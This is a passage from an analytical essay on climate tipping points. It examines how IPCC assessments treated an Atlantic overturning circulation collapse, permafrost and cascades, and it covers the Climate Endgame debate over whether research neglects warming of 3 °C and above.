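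That inference is only as reliable as the models, which may share faults. The impacts volume of the Fourth Assessment also reported low confidence about how much climate change it would take to trigger an abrupt transition, which is hard to reconcile with a firm limit on the probability of one.

In 2013, the Fifth Assessment still rated a collapse of the Atlantic circulation before 2100 "very unlikely". The IPCC's 2019 report on the ocean and ice gave the same rating, but added that a collapse by 2300 was about as likely as not under high emissions. In 2021, the Sixth Assessment dropped the probability and stated with only medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would happen before 2100.

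According to the IPCC's ocean chapter, biases in the models, and tuning that favours stability, make the simulated circulation unrealistically stable. In many models, for example, the circulation carries fresh water into the Atlantic at its southern end, so weakening makes the Atlantic saltier and helps the circulation recover. Observations suggest that it carries fresh water out, so a weaker circulation would leave more fresh water behind and weaken further. When researchers corrected the salinity of one model in 2017, a collapse became more likely. The models also left out meltwater from Greenland, and a 2021 study had found that even small changes in fresh water could set off a collapse.

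The IPCC had not raised its estimate of the risk. McSweeney (2021) notes in *IPCC: How the AR6 WG1 summary for policymakers compares to its predecessor* that, under the IPCC's guidelines, the new wording suggests there was too little evidence to give a likelihood. If a collapse would cause a loss of 100 on the scale of the invented example in the first section, "very unlikely" limits its contribution to expected loss to 10. Planners who need such a limit now have to get it from another source, because "medium confidence" doesn't set one.

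Many readers missed the change. Two years later, the University of Copenhagen (2023) announced that new calculations contradicted the latest IPCC report, which it said described an abrupt change as "very unlikely".

Both verdicts also apply only to abrupt change, which according to Keating means change over three decades or less in the IPCC's usage. A collapse that began in 2060 and lasted a century would therefore be consistent with either statement. René van Westen, an oceanographer at Utrecht University, told Carbon Brief that the simulated circulation might still measure 12 Sv in 2100 when it was "already collapsing".

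The same chapter became more cautious about a claim that pointed towards danger. In 2019 the IPCC had medium confidence that the circulation had weakened since the late nineteenth century. The Sixth Assessment lowered this to low confidence because indirect records disagreed with each other and with the models. A wish to avoid drama would explain that change, but that wish alone would hardly explain why the chapter also withdrew the reassuring probability.

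### Forecasting the date of a collapse

The best-known challenge to the IPCC came from Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), a physicist and a statistician in Copenhagen. Their paper, *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, relies on the fact that a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Its fluctuations then grow larger and last longer, and both changes may show up in old measurements.

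Nobody measured the circulation continuously before 2004, so they used an index based on sea surface temperature from 1870 to 2020. They took the temperature of the ocean south of Greenland and subtracted twice the global average warming. They assumed that this index, x, follows the equation

dx = −[A (x − m)² + λ] dt + σ dB

The bracketed term pulls x back towards its stable value, and the last term adds random shocks. A, m and σ are constants estimated from the data. The quantity λ represents the pressure on the circulation, which is negative while a stable state exists and reaches zero at the tipping point. The index recovers from shocks at a rate α = 2√(A|λ|), and its variance is σ²/(2α). When λ has moved three quarters of the way to zero, the index recovers half as fast and its variance has doubled.

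The variance and persistence of the fluctuations, measured in 50-year windows, rose above their normal range around 1970 and stayed there. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed λ was approaching zero at a steady pace and calculated a most likely tipping date of 2057. Their 95% interval was 2034 to 2128 in the preprint of April 2023. In an interview with The Conversation, they gave the interval as 2025 to 2095 and complained that it had been misread, since they thought a collapse as early as 2025 highly unlikely. Keating gives the interval as 2037 to 2109.

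Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's equation already contains a tipping point, so their method can estimate when the Atlantic circulation will tip but can hardly test whether it will. The result also depends on how much global warming is subtracted from the temperature of the patch of ocean used to track the circulation. If the globe warms by 1 °C and the patch by 0.5 °C, subtracting the global warming once gives a fall of 0.5 °C, and subtracting it twice gives a fall of 1.5 °C. They subtracted it twice because that best matched recent direct measurements, which cover only a small part of the record. Winds and air pollution can also change the patch's temperature without any change in the circulation.

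In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) tested statistical early warning signals against a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, which they simulated by adding fresh water to the North Atlantic in a full climate model. They found that the signals depended heavily on which period before the collapse they analysed. They instead proposed a physical indicator, the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic, which reaches a minimum before the model tips. From estimates that combine observations with ocean models, they concluded that the real circulation is "on route to tipping", though they gave no date.

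Dozens of climate scientists wrote to the ministers of the Nordic countries in 2024 to warn of a collapse and urge faster emission cuts. Iceland designated a possible collapse a national security concern in 2025. The Nordic Council of Ministers published a review of the risk in February 2026 and, according to *AMOC Observation as Critical Infrastructure*, called for long-term funding to monitor the currents.

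### What happens after 2100

Most climate simulations stop in 2100 because longer ones take too much computing time. *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse* (Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues, 2025) examined those that continued to 2300 or beyond. In every model with the highest emissions, the circulation below the surface layer fell to less than 6 Sv, a common threshold for collapse, as it did in some runs with lower emissions. Keating reports the results as 67% of runs with very high emissions, 30% with medium and 25% with low. Like the share of climateprediction.net runs with a very high sensitivity, these shares are not probabilities, since they depend on which groups happened to extend their models.

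Other work by van Westen and co-authors puts the threshold at about 2.5 °C of global warming. They based this on the point at which the surface of the northern Atlantic starts to gain buoyancy over the year instead of losing it, so that the water no longer becomes dense enough to sink. In their analysis, a collapse could begin as soon as 2063 under medium emissions. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) adds that the speed of warming also matters, because the circulation may not keep up with a stable state that still exists. Warming from 1.5 °C now to 2.5 °C in 2060 would require a rate of 0.29 °C per decade, within the projected range of 0.27 to 0.36 °C.

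Jonathan Baker and colleagues at the UK's Met Office and the University of Exeter tested 34 climate models under extreme greenhouse gas levels and freshwater input. The Atlantic circulation weakened in all of them but did not collapse this century, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. The Met Office's *Climate change: AMOC likely to withstand future warming* presents this as support for the Sixth Assessment. An oceanographer consulted by Science Media Centre Spain objected that the team had not shown how sensitive the results were when tested against observations. A second 2025 study used measurements to narrow the models' range and projected that the circulation would weaken by 18 to 43% by 2100, even with very high emissions.

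Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues (2026), in *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, tested one of the reasons the IPCC had given for doubting the models. They ran a model with the correct direction of salt transport, with and without a high estimate of Greenland's meltwater, which reached 0.09 Sv by 2100 and more than 0.3 Sv by 2300. To provoke a collapse, researchers often add 0.3 Sv at once. When researchers did this in eight models, the circulation later recovered in half of them.

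The meltwater made a modest difference before 2100 and a large one later. By 2300 the circulation had fallen to 7.5 Sv without meltwater and about 3.5 Sv with it, but it weakened in step with cumulative emissions and never dropped suddenly. When Mehling and colleagues then lowered carbon dioxide to its 2015 level over 170 years and stopped the meltwater, the circulation returned to around 20 Sv within 50 years. A circulation of 3.5 Sv counts as collapsed by the 6 Sv threshold, but it did not tip, because the change was neither abrupt nor irreversible. These studies therefore disagree partly about what counts as a collapse. Europe would lose most of the heat the circulation carries there either way, but only an irreversible collapse would persist for centuries after the world had removed the excess carbon dioxide.

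Drijfhout, with Sanchez-Franks, has since questioned whether the models in the 2025 study are reliable. They point out that some of the models have too high a climate sensitivity and respond too strongly to cleaner air, so the ocean may warm too fast. The models are also too coarse to simulate eddies, which might keep heat near the surface currents and away from the places where water sinks. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks say nobody has properly checked whether the models are too unstable, though they don't claim that they are. For years researchers had worried almost exclusively that models were too stable.

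### Expert opinion in 2026

In April 2026 a study led by Valentin Portman of the French institute Inria combined models with ocean observations and projected a slowdown of 42 to 58% by 2100. The Independent's *Atlantic Ocean current collapse now 'almost inevitable'* (2026) reported this as a nearly certain collapse, although a slowdown of 51%, the study's central figure for medium emissions, would leave about half the flow. Stefan Rahmstorf, who had also worked on the 2025 shutdown study, told *The Guardian* that scientists once thought the chance of a shutdown was "maybe 5%" and that it now looked like more than 50%. His remark, quoted in *Atlantic current system AMOC now looks far more likely to collapse*, gives no date for the shutdown, so it does not directly contradict the IPCC, whose conclusion covers only the period to 2100.

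Other specialists are much less sure. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 workshop of 61 experts. Participants broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken as the world warms. They also agreed that twenty years of direct measurements are not enough to separate a human influence from natural swings, and that statistical early warnings are not yet fit for use on the real ocean, partly because of false alarms. The evidence that the circulation stopped completely during the last ice age and its aftermath is weaker than many had believed.

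Researchers disagree about whether the Atlantic circulation has already weakened since 1850, and about whether it could tip under realistic emissions. The titles of two recent preprints state opposite conclusions: *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) and *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026). A new physical clue favours the first. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) simulated a collapse in a detailed ocean model and found that the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites have recorded a slow northward drift since 1993, but no jump.

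The workshop organisers recommend studying collapse in models with rising carbon dioxide instead of added fresh water, because the two affect the circulation differently. This weakens the case built on freshwater experiments, including the 2024 and 2026 studies by van Westen and Dijkstra. Because specialists are so divided, the IPCC was right to withdraw the 10% limit, and a new figure of 50% would have no better support.

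A halt to deep mixing south of Greenland may be more probable than a full collapse of the Atlantic circulation, though it gets far less public attention. It could cool the surrounding region within about a decade while the wider circulation continued. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic*, a 2025 review, cites estimates of 45.5% for such abrupt cooling from models of the Fifth Assessment's generation and 36.4% from newer models.

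### Permafrost, forests and chain reactions

The IPCC has discussed tipping points in general for 25 years, though often under other names. In 2001 its Third Assessment listed "large-scale discontinuities" among five reasons for concern about warming. The Fifth had a section on potentially abrupt or irreversible changes, and the Sixth listed such changes in tables and assessed each one.

The most widely used set of tipping thresholds comes from a 2022 paper in *Science* by David Armstrong McKay and colleagues. They reviewed more than 200 papers and judged how much global warming would probably tip each system. Their estimates for several systems are more alarming than the Sixth Assessment's conclusions. This section takes those conclusions from climatetippingpoints.info's *What does the new IPCC report say about climate tipping points* (2021).

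| System | Threshold in Armstrong McKay and colleagues | Sixth Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8–3) | Not classed as a tipping element; full recovery impossible after about half is lost |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1–3) | Limited evidence for irreversible loss below 3 °C |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C (2–6) | Dieback this century has a low likelihood |
| AMOC | 4 °C (1.4–8) | Medium confidence in no abrupt collapse before 2100 |

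The ranges are wide and rest on the judgment of one team. Part of the contrast also arises because a threshold is the warming at which a change becomes unavoidable, even if it takes thousands of years, while several of the IPCC's conclusions concern what will happen by 2100. An ice sheet could pass its threshold in 2040 but have lost little ice by 2100.

Permafrost, the frozen ground of the far north, is the most often cited omission. As it thaws, microbes turn its carbon into carbon dioxide and methane, which cause more warming. Brysse and colleagues had noted that earlier projections left out this feedback, and most models in the Fifth Assessment still lacked it. The IPCC did discuss it in that report, in a question-and-answer section on whether thawing could substantially increase warming. In 2018 the IPCC allowed for such feedbacks by subtracting a flat 100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide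 from the amount humanity could still emit.

The Sixth Assessment estimated that permafrost would release about 18 billion tonnes of carbon as carbon dioxide by 2100 for each degree of global warming, with a range of 3 to 41. Human activity emits around 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year. The assessment also estimated that losing all tropical rainforest would release up to 200 billion tonnes of carbon and add about 0.3 °C of warming. At that rate, the permafrost carbon released by three degrees of warming would add about 0.08 °C, or nearly 0.2 °C at the top of the range. Sudden collapses of thawing ground could increase this, but few models include them. Earlier projections therefore left out some warming, but on current evidence the omission changed projections for this century much less than the uncertainty in climate sensitivity does.

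Small or improbable changes can be dangerous together if one sets off another. Suppose two systems each have a 10% chance of tipping. If they are independent, the chance that both tip is 1%. If the second tips in half the cases where the first does, the chance is 5%. Nico Wunderling, who studies such cascades at the Potsdam Institute, considers the AMOC the strongest link between tipping elements because it affects ice, winds and rainfall. A collapse might dry parts of the Amazon and leave more heat in the Southern Ocean, near the Antarctic ice. A 2026 study found that it would also raise atmospheric carbon dioxide by 47 to 83 parts per million, which would add about 0.2 °C to global temperature.

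But the size of these links is poorly known, and some work in the other direction. A colder North Atlantic, for instance, would slow the melting of Greenland. Mehling and colleagues tested one link, from Greenland's ice to the Atlantic circulation. In their model, meltwater increased the circulation's weakening by up to 40% by the late 23rd century but did not set off a sudden collapse.

### What the IPCC could have reported earlier

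Much of the alarming evidence is too recent to count against the older assessments. Armstrong McKay and colleagues' thresholds, van Westen and colleagues' simulated collapse, and Drijfhout and colleagues' results to 2300 all appeared after the Sixth Assessment's cutoff date. Simulations made for the Fifth Assessment contained the abrupt cooling south of Greenland, but the analysis that found it did not appear until 2017.

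The Fifth Assessment's 2013 judgment that a collapse this century was "very unlikely" is harder to defend. The climate scientist Paul Valdes had argued in 2011 that models were too stable to simulate abrupt change, and the Sixth Assessment later cited his paper among its reasons for dropping the probability. Two models of the time eventually showed a slow shutdown under the highest emissions. The Fifth Assessment did warn in its Summary that a collapse after 2100 could not be excluded. For this century, it could have stated its judgment with a confidence level instead of a probability, as the Sixth Assessment did eight years later. This would have required more doubt about the models but no new research.

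The IPCC could have published a rough correction for permafrost alongside its temperature projections, as it did with its carbon budget in 2018. The literature on the Amazon was thinner. Only some models show a sudden dieback, so the "low likelihood" rating again depends on models that may lack the relevant processes. A draft of the Sixth Assessment's impacts volume reportedly identified twelve tipping points, but the published volume has no such list. Without the drafting record, nobody can say whether the IPCC dropped the list out of caution or because the twelve had too little in common.

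### The dispute over the term

Robert Kopp, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *Nature Climate Change* in 2024 that the phrase "tipping point" lumps together very different processes and conveys urgency without making clear what to do. They also argued that it encourages people to mistake political targets such as 1.5 °C for physical thresholds. In their view, the real thresholds are too uncertain to make good policy goals, and talk of them can draw attention away from the heatwaves, floods and rising seas that get worse with every fraction of a degree. It is hard to attribute Oppenheimer's position to complacency, because he had complained in 2007 that the IPCC's search for consensus hid extreme outcomes.

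The history of the AMOC debate partly supports the critics. Scientists use "collapse" to mean the start of an irreversible decline, the end of one, or any circulation below 6 Sv. In 2024, about 19% of news articles on the AMOC mentioned *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film in which the currents fail almost overnight. People often cite Arctic summer sea ice as the textbook example of a tipping point, although the Sixth Assessment found no threshold beyond which its loss sustains itself.

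Those who defend the term "tipping point" can answer that gradual harm and thresholds call for different decisions. Global Tipping Points (2023) predicts that such changes will threaten the stability of societies, and a curve that rises smoothly with temperature would leave that danger out. If damage is gradual and reversible, acting ten years late adds ten years of damage, but if the delay carries the ocean past a threshold, later cuts may not bring the old climate back. The idea has not always distracted governments either, since the Nordic countries responded with plans for monitoring. The critics' remedy of naming the specific process would serve both sides, because "deep mixing stops south of Greenland within a decade" is more useful to a minister than "the Atlantic tips".

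## Whether warming of 3 °C and more was neglected

Governments will learn little about a much hotter world if IPCC reports rarely discuss one, even if every range and threshold in them is right. Critics who counted the temperatures in IPCC reports found few mentions of 3 °C and above, and they want more research on catastrophe. Other critics counted emissions scenarios and found that the hottest one dominates the reports on impacts. They think scientists already emphasise catastrophe too much.

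### How often the reports name each temperature

Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Betting on the best case*, searched six IPCC reports from 2013 to 2019 for every temperature in the form "X °C". The reports were the three volumes of the Fifth Assessment and three special reports, on 1.5 °C of warming, on land, and on the ocean and ice. They compared how often each temperature appeared with the probability of that much warming.

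The probabilities came from *Climate Shock* (2015), a book by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, which gives the chance of each level of warming for a given concentration of greenhouse gases. Jehn and colleagues used the probabilities for 550 and 700 parts per million (ppm). They expected governments' stated policies and plans to lead to 550 ppm, while many of the scenarios that climate researchers use pass 700 ppm by 2100.

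| Warming | Probability at 700 ppm | Share of temperature mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C or more | About two-thirds | Just over 10% |
| 6 °C or more | 10% | Under 1% |

Warming of 3 °C, the most probable outcome at 700 ppm, accounted for less than 3% of mentions, while 1.5 °C accounted for more than half. Jehn and colleagues concluded that researchers severely neglect warming of 3 °C and above.

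Jehn and colleagues measured wording in IPCC reports as a stand-in for research, and acknowledged that the two do not match neatly. The match is poor for at least one subject, the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. *Scientific literature on carbon dioxide removal revealed as much larger*, a 2025 study, found that the Sixth Assessment cited only about 2% of the studies on that subject, and that its choice of topics differed greatly from the literature's. Jehn and colleagues also searched two databases of academic papers. The pattern looked similar, but there were too many false matches to give firm numbers.

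### Problems with the comparison

The IPCC count also included false matches. Jehn and colleagues checked the mentions of 5 to 10 °C by hand and found that the share referring to a change in global average temperature ranged from none at 10 °C to 57% at 7 °C. Most of the mentions that did refer to such a change concerned the warming since the last ice age or possible values of climate sensitivity. The Fifth Assessment's volume on impacts mentions 8 °C only three times, once about local warming in the Arctic and once about the best temperature for salmon.

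Such errors strengthen the conclusion, because they mean that real coverage of extreme warming is even thinner than the count suggests. But the search also missed relevant passages. A paragraph on harvests "under RCP8.5 in 2100" describes a world roughly 4 °C warmer, but it isn't counted unless the temperature also appears in it. Mentions of 1.5 and 2 °C, on the other hand, can refer only to political targets, so a sentence about the history of the Paris Agreement counts as much as one about coral reefs in a world 1.5 °C warmer. The count also includes the volume on cutting emissions, where those targets are bound to appear often.

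Governments had requested the special report on 1.5 °C at the Paris summit in 2015, so it was bound to mention that figure often. When Jehn and colleagues excluded the report from their analysis, mentions of 1.5 °C fell but were still well above what the probability of that warming would justify, and more common than mentions of anything above 4 °C.

The choice of 700 ppm makes more difference. Wagner and Weitzman's curve gives a median climate sensitivity of 2.6 °C, with an 11% chance of more than 4.5 °C. At 700 ppm, warming exceeds 3 °C if sensitivity is above about 2.3 °C, which has a probability of about 62% on their curve. At 550 ppm, warming exceeds 3 °C only if sensitivity is above about 3.1 °C, which has a probability of about 35%. The chance of warming above 6 °C is about 11% at 700 ppm and about 3% at 550 ppm.

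Jehn and colleagues argue that the gap between the reports' focus and the probabilities is not sensitive to the concentration. But they also report that the two overlap at 550 ppm if the special report is excluded. They thought the world was unlikely to stay at such low levels without radical change, yet they also expected stated policies and plans to lead to 550 ppm. Much of the gap therefore disappears at that concentration if the special report is left out, although the reports may still say too little about the hottest outcomes.

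A further problem is that the curve shows eventual warming. Wagner and Weitzman explain in *New Climate-Economic Thinking* that the temperatures on it would arrive over decades and centuries. Jehn and colleagues, however, introduce their argument with warming by the end of this century, the period that most IPCC projections cover. Eventual warming and warming by the end of the century can differ by a lot because the oceans warm slowly.

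Estimates of eventual warming also assume that the concentration stays constant. If emissions stopped, the oceans would keep absorbing carbon dioxide, so the concentration would fall. The temperature would then stay roughly level for about a century instead of climbing to its eventual value. *Good news on climate change*, an essay written after the IPCC's 2021 report, puts the chance of more than 6 °C well below 1% if current policies continue and emissions stop in 2100.

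The essay attributes the fall from Wagner and Weitzman's 11% chance of eventual warming above 6 °C to lower expected emissions and a thinner upper tail for climate sensitivity. The thinner tail can explain only part of the fall, since Sherwood and colleagues' main estimate still gives about a 7% chance at 700 ppm. Most of the fall must come from lower emissions and from no longer counting warming that would arrive only after centuries at a constant concentration. The essay also leaves out futures in which governments abandon their policies or emissions continue after 2100.

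Jehn and colleagues understated the gap by describing Wagner and Weitzman's concentrations as carbon dioxide alone. Wagner and Weitzman had counted all greenhouse gases, converting the others into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. When the air held 400 ppm of carbon dioxide, the equivalent total was 440 to 480 ppm, not counting the cooling effect of aerosols. A world with 700 ppm of carbon dioxide would therefore probably warm more than Jehn and colleagues assumed.

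With these corrections, the finding about 6 °C no longer holds for this century. The finding about 3 °C is better supported, since a probability of 35% is still more than three times the share of mentions. But this comparison assumes that coverage should be proportional to probability. If it were proportional to expected loss instead, the hotter outcomes would get more space.

### The shift towards the political targets

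*Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn et al., 2022) extended the count to every IPCC report up to April 2022, about 11,000 temperature mentions in all. In the first four assessments, temperatures above and below 2 °C came up about equally often. The Fifth concentrated on 2 °C, and the Sixth on 1.5 and 2 °C, with only 14% of its mentions above 2 °C. The special report on 1.5 °C was not the main reason for this shift, because 1.5 °C made up 49% of the mentions with that report included and 45% without it.

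The co-authors considered whether better estimates of climate sensitivity had made high temperatures less relevant, but those estimates ruled out very low values as well as very high ones. They also considered whether assessment authors had turned their attention to the middle of the century, when warming will be smaller, but the years named in the last three assessments had a fairly similar distribution. They concluded that the political targets were the likely cause.

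The dates suggest that scientists were answering the question governments had asked, rather than avoiding high temperatures out of a dislike of drama. Governments formally adopted the 2 °C goal in 2010, before the Fifth Assessment, and added 1.5 °C as an aspiration in 2015, before the Sixth. If scientists disliked drama, they should have avoided high temperatures in the earlier reports too.

The IPCC's reports grew more alarming over the same period. The IPCC rates the risk for each of five "reasons for concern", which include extreme weather and the loss of threatened ecosystems. *Climate Endgame*, by Kemp and colleagues, reports that the Sixth Assessment rated all five risks very high at temperatures between 1.2 and 4.5 °C, whereas the Fifth gave only two of them that rating. According to the Sixth, half to three-quarters of the world's people could face life-threatening heat and humidity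 by 2100. An assessment can mention lower temperatures more often because scientists have found them to be more dangerous than previously thought.

### What *Climate Endgame* proposed

Luke Kemp, an existential risk researcher at Cambridge, helped write both studies of IPCC temperature mentions. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues used the results to argue that scientists had dangerously neglected the worst outcomes. They first defined their terms, because researchers had never agreed on what "catastrophic climate change" meant.

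| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | Global warming of 3 °C or more by 2100 |
| Global decimation risk | Chance of losing at least 10% of the world's population, with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades |
| Global catastrophic risk | The same, but with a loss of 25% |
| Societal collapse | Fragmentation or failure of states, with fast, lasting and large losses |
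| Latent risk | A danger that is dormant in some conditions and becomes active in others |

Kemp and colleagues concede that the percentages are partly arbitrary. They chose 10% to mark a loss with historical precedent and 25% to mark one without. They picked 3 °C because it is well above the political targets, because all five reasons for concern are at high or very high risk at that temperature, and because self-amplifying changes become more likely and impacts harder to predict. Since they define extreme warming by temperature and catastrophe by death toll, either could occur without the other.

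"Climate Endgame" gives four reasons to think that warming could cause a catastrophe. The first is that changes in climate contributed to the collapse or transformation of earlier societies and to all five mass extinctions in the fossil record. The paper warns against reading too much into premodern cases. Modern trade can bring food to a region whose harvest has failed, but a tightly connected economy can also spread a failure.

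Warming could also set off other disasters, such as a war or an epidemic. It could weaken many systems at once, and food shortages, lost land and economic damage might then combine into a general breakdown, much as local failures spread through the world's banks in 2007 and 2008. Finally, it could prevent recovery from another disaster. A country that copes with poor harvests in normal times might not cope with them after a nuclear war. Kemp and colleagues call this a latent risk.

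Their evidence is stronger for the hazards than for the deaths. If emissions are fairly high and the population grows fast, about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by 2070, compared with 30 million today. Many of these places are in countries that are politically fragile now, though nobody knows how fragile they will be in 2070. In the four main maize-growing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% with 2 °C of warming to 86% with 4 °C.

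A lost harvest becomes a famine only if reserves, trade and aid also fail. Kemp and colleagues find that research on this step is missing. They cite a review of climate and health research in which only 189 (9%) of 2,143 papers had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine, conflict and migration. Another study mapped the connections between climate change, food insecurity and contributors to collapse, using evidence from just 41 studies.

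Kemp and colleagues blame the gap on the Paris targets, on scientists' habit of erring on the side of least drama, and on the IPCC's consensus procedures. They also say that complex risk assessments are hard to do. This last explanation deserves more weight than they give it. Political targets could explain why researchers wrote about 2 °C instead of 4 °C, but not why they had also done little work on how famine or conflict might spread at 2 °C.

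"Climate Endgame" proposes research into what state the Earth could reach under extreme warming over the long term, and into how warming could kill or sicken people on a massive scale through famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases spread by insects and other carriers. It also proposes studying why some societies break down under stress while others hold.

The fourth part would combine the results in "integrated catastrophe assessments". Researchers could, for example, adapt models built to explain the financial crisis, run standard disaster scenarios through them, and look for places where shortages or bans on food exports would do the most harm. Expert surveys would help where the models lacked data.

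Kemp and colleagues also proposed that the IPCC write a special report on catastrophic climate change, which none of its 14 special reports had covered. A special report on tipping points had already been suggested for the Seventh Assessment, and they wanted to broaden it.

### The highest scenario in half of all mentions

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study catastrophe but disputed that the field had neglected it. In the impacts volumes of the Fifth and Sixth Assessments, roughly half of all scenario mentions are of the highest emissions scenario, RCP8.5 or its successor SSP5-8.5, which many researchers now consider implausible. Roger Pielke Jr. added, in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?* (2022), that a Google Scholar search found about 20 new studies a day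 using that scenario.

In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answered that a scenario describes emissions. A researcher can use RCP8.5 to calculate maize yields without asking whether anyone would starve. Moderate warming could also end in catastrophe if societies were fragile enough, and a count of studies using high-emissions scenarios would leave out any research on that possibility.

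The two counts do not contradict each other. A chapter could contain ten mentions of temperatures, nine of them 1.5 or 2 °C and one of them 3 °C or more, and ten mentions of scenarios, five of them RCP8.5. Temperatures of 3 °C and above would then make up 10% of the first count, and RCP8.5, the hottest scenario, would make up half of the second.

| What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Temperatures in six IPCC reports, 2013–2019 | Just over 10% were 3 °C or more |
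| Temperatures in the Sixth Assessment | 14% were above 2 °C |
| Scenarios in the last two impacts volumes | About half were the highest one |
| Papers on climate and health | 9% discussed extreme or systemic effects in detail |
| IPCC special reports, up to 2022 | None of 14 was about catastrophe |

Nigel Arnell, a climate scientist at the University of Reading who was not involved in *Climate Endgame*, said there were more studies of high emissions than Kemp and colleagues recognised. But he agreed that these studies tended to examine direct impacts rather than the cascading risks that could lead to famine or war (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to perspective piece commenting on exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios*, 2022).

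The claim that research severely neglects warming above 3 °C is too broad. Scientists have extensively studied what the highest emissions scenario, SSP5-8.5, would do to crops, rivers and coasts. Kemp and colleagues themselves argue that stronger feedbacks could produce the same temperatures with lower emissions. If so, these studies remain informative even if the scenario's coal use is implausible.

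The scenario count also has weaknesses. A study can use the highest scenario but stop at mid-century, before the warming becomes extreme. Warming under SSP5-8.5 reaches only 3.2 °C around 2070 in the projections that Kemp and colleagues mapped. Pielke's daily figure comes from a search for terms, so some of those papers may contain little about a hot world.

### Can a richer world collapse?

Burgess and colleagues also doubted that plausible warming would be catastrophic. Their preferred high-end scenario, SSP2-4.5, leads to 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. Economists' projections of how much this would reduce world output range from about 2 to 15%. Even in a scenario with pessimistic economic growth, income per person more than doubles in most countries. If incomes doubled and warming then cut them by 15%, people would still be 70% richer than today.

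What We Owe the Future's *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023) likewise reports that most models project higher average living standards at plausible levels of warming, although the costs will fall disproportionately on poorer people. It puts the expected rise in income per person this century at several hundred per cent.

Kemp and colleagues replied that such models have well-known flaws, and that climate policy is better thought of as insurance. Their objection has merit, because researchers often set the rate of economic growth in advance and leave out the spread of crises from one system to another. A model built that way can estimate how much warming would slow growth, but it can hardly show an economy collapsing. Still, the projections make collapse from ordinary, gradual damage less plausible, so anyone who expects collapse needs to explain how the damage would spread.

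The two sides also disagreed about the effects of warning about catastrophe. Burgess and colleagues warned that fear can be used to justify cruelty. Mistaken forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s had contributed to forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy. Kemp and colleagues answered that false reassurance can also lead to dangerous policies, and that research on nuclear winter had encouraged disarmament. Pielke cites the historian Lawrence Badash, who found that the Reagan administration had instead used nuclear winter to defend its arms build-up. This history is relevant to how scientists present their findings, but it does not show whether they have done enough research.

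### One in twenty or one in ten billion

To illustrate their case, Kemp and colleagues divided climate risk into five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. They calculated that if each layer had a 99% chance of a non-catastrophic outcome, there would still be a 5% chance of catastrophe overall.

Kemp and colleagues assumed that one failure among the five layers is enough. If each layer has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, so their arithmetic was right. Pielke called their calculation a simple mathematical error that inflated the risk 500 million times. He argued that they should have multiplied the five chances together, which gives one in ten billion, but that is the chance that all five layers fail.

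Kemp and colleagues' assumption that any one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe is harder to defend. High emissions alone do not kill a quarter of humanity, since the climate also has to respond and the damage has to reach people who cannot cope with it. If a catastrophe required at least two of the five failures, and the failures were independent, the probability would be about 0.1%. They are not independent, as Kemp and colleagues acknowledge. Severe impacts make societies more fragile, for instance, which raises the chance of several failures together.

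Nobody measured the 1% figures, so neither answer is an estimate of the actual risk. But the example shows why more studies of emissions and crop yields cannot replace research on cascades. Requiring two failures instead of one cuts the result about fiftyfold, far more than most refinements to a crop model would change it.

### Research since 2022

Ilan Kelman, another scientist in the exchange, wanted new work to connect with decades of earlier research in other disciplines. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) agreed in *Reply to Kelman*, and noted that he too considered catastrophic scenarios neglected. In *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, they supported that group's call for democratic and inclusive governance. Apart from the objections of Burgess and his co-authors, most of the dispute was about how to study catastrophe.

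*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, a 2023 paper, argues that societal collapse is a "non-negligible risk" based on the evidence in recent IPCC reports. It does not predict a collapse or give it a probability. It reviews earlier warnings about 4 °C of warming, including a World Bank report that said institutions might become much less effective at adapting, or even collapse. This supports taking the danger seriously, but it does not supply the missing estimates of how a failed harvest would lead to mass deaths.

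Work on chain reactions in the climate itself has become more precise. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) reviews mathematical methods for studying them and describes a "two-phase" cascade, in which one system tips without immediately tipping the next. The second tips only if the pressure on it keeps growing, so action taken after the first has tipped could still save the second.

If societies sometimes fail in the same way, food reserves or an agreement to keep exporting food could stop a bad harvest from causing a famine. Testing this would require the research on trade, conflict and government that Kemp and colleagues asked for. The research gap is therefore narrowing faster for ice, oceans and forests than for human societies.

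## The worst-case emissions scenario and its withdrawal in 2026

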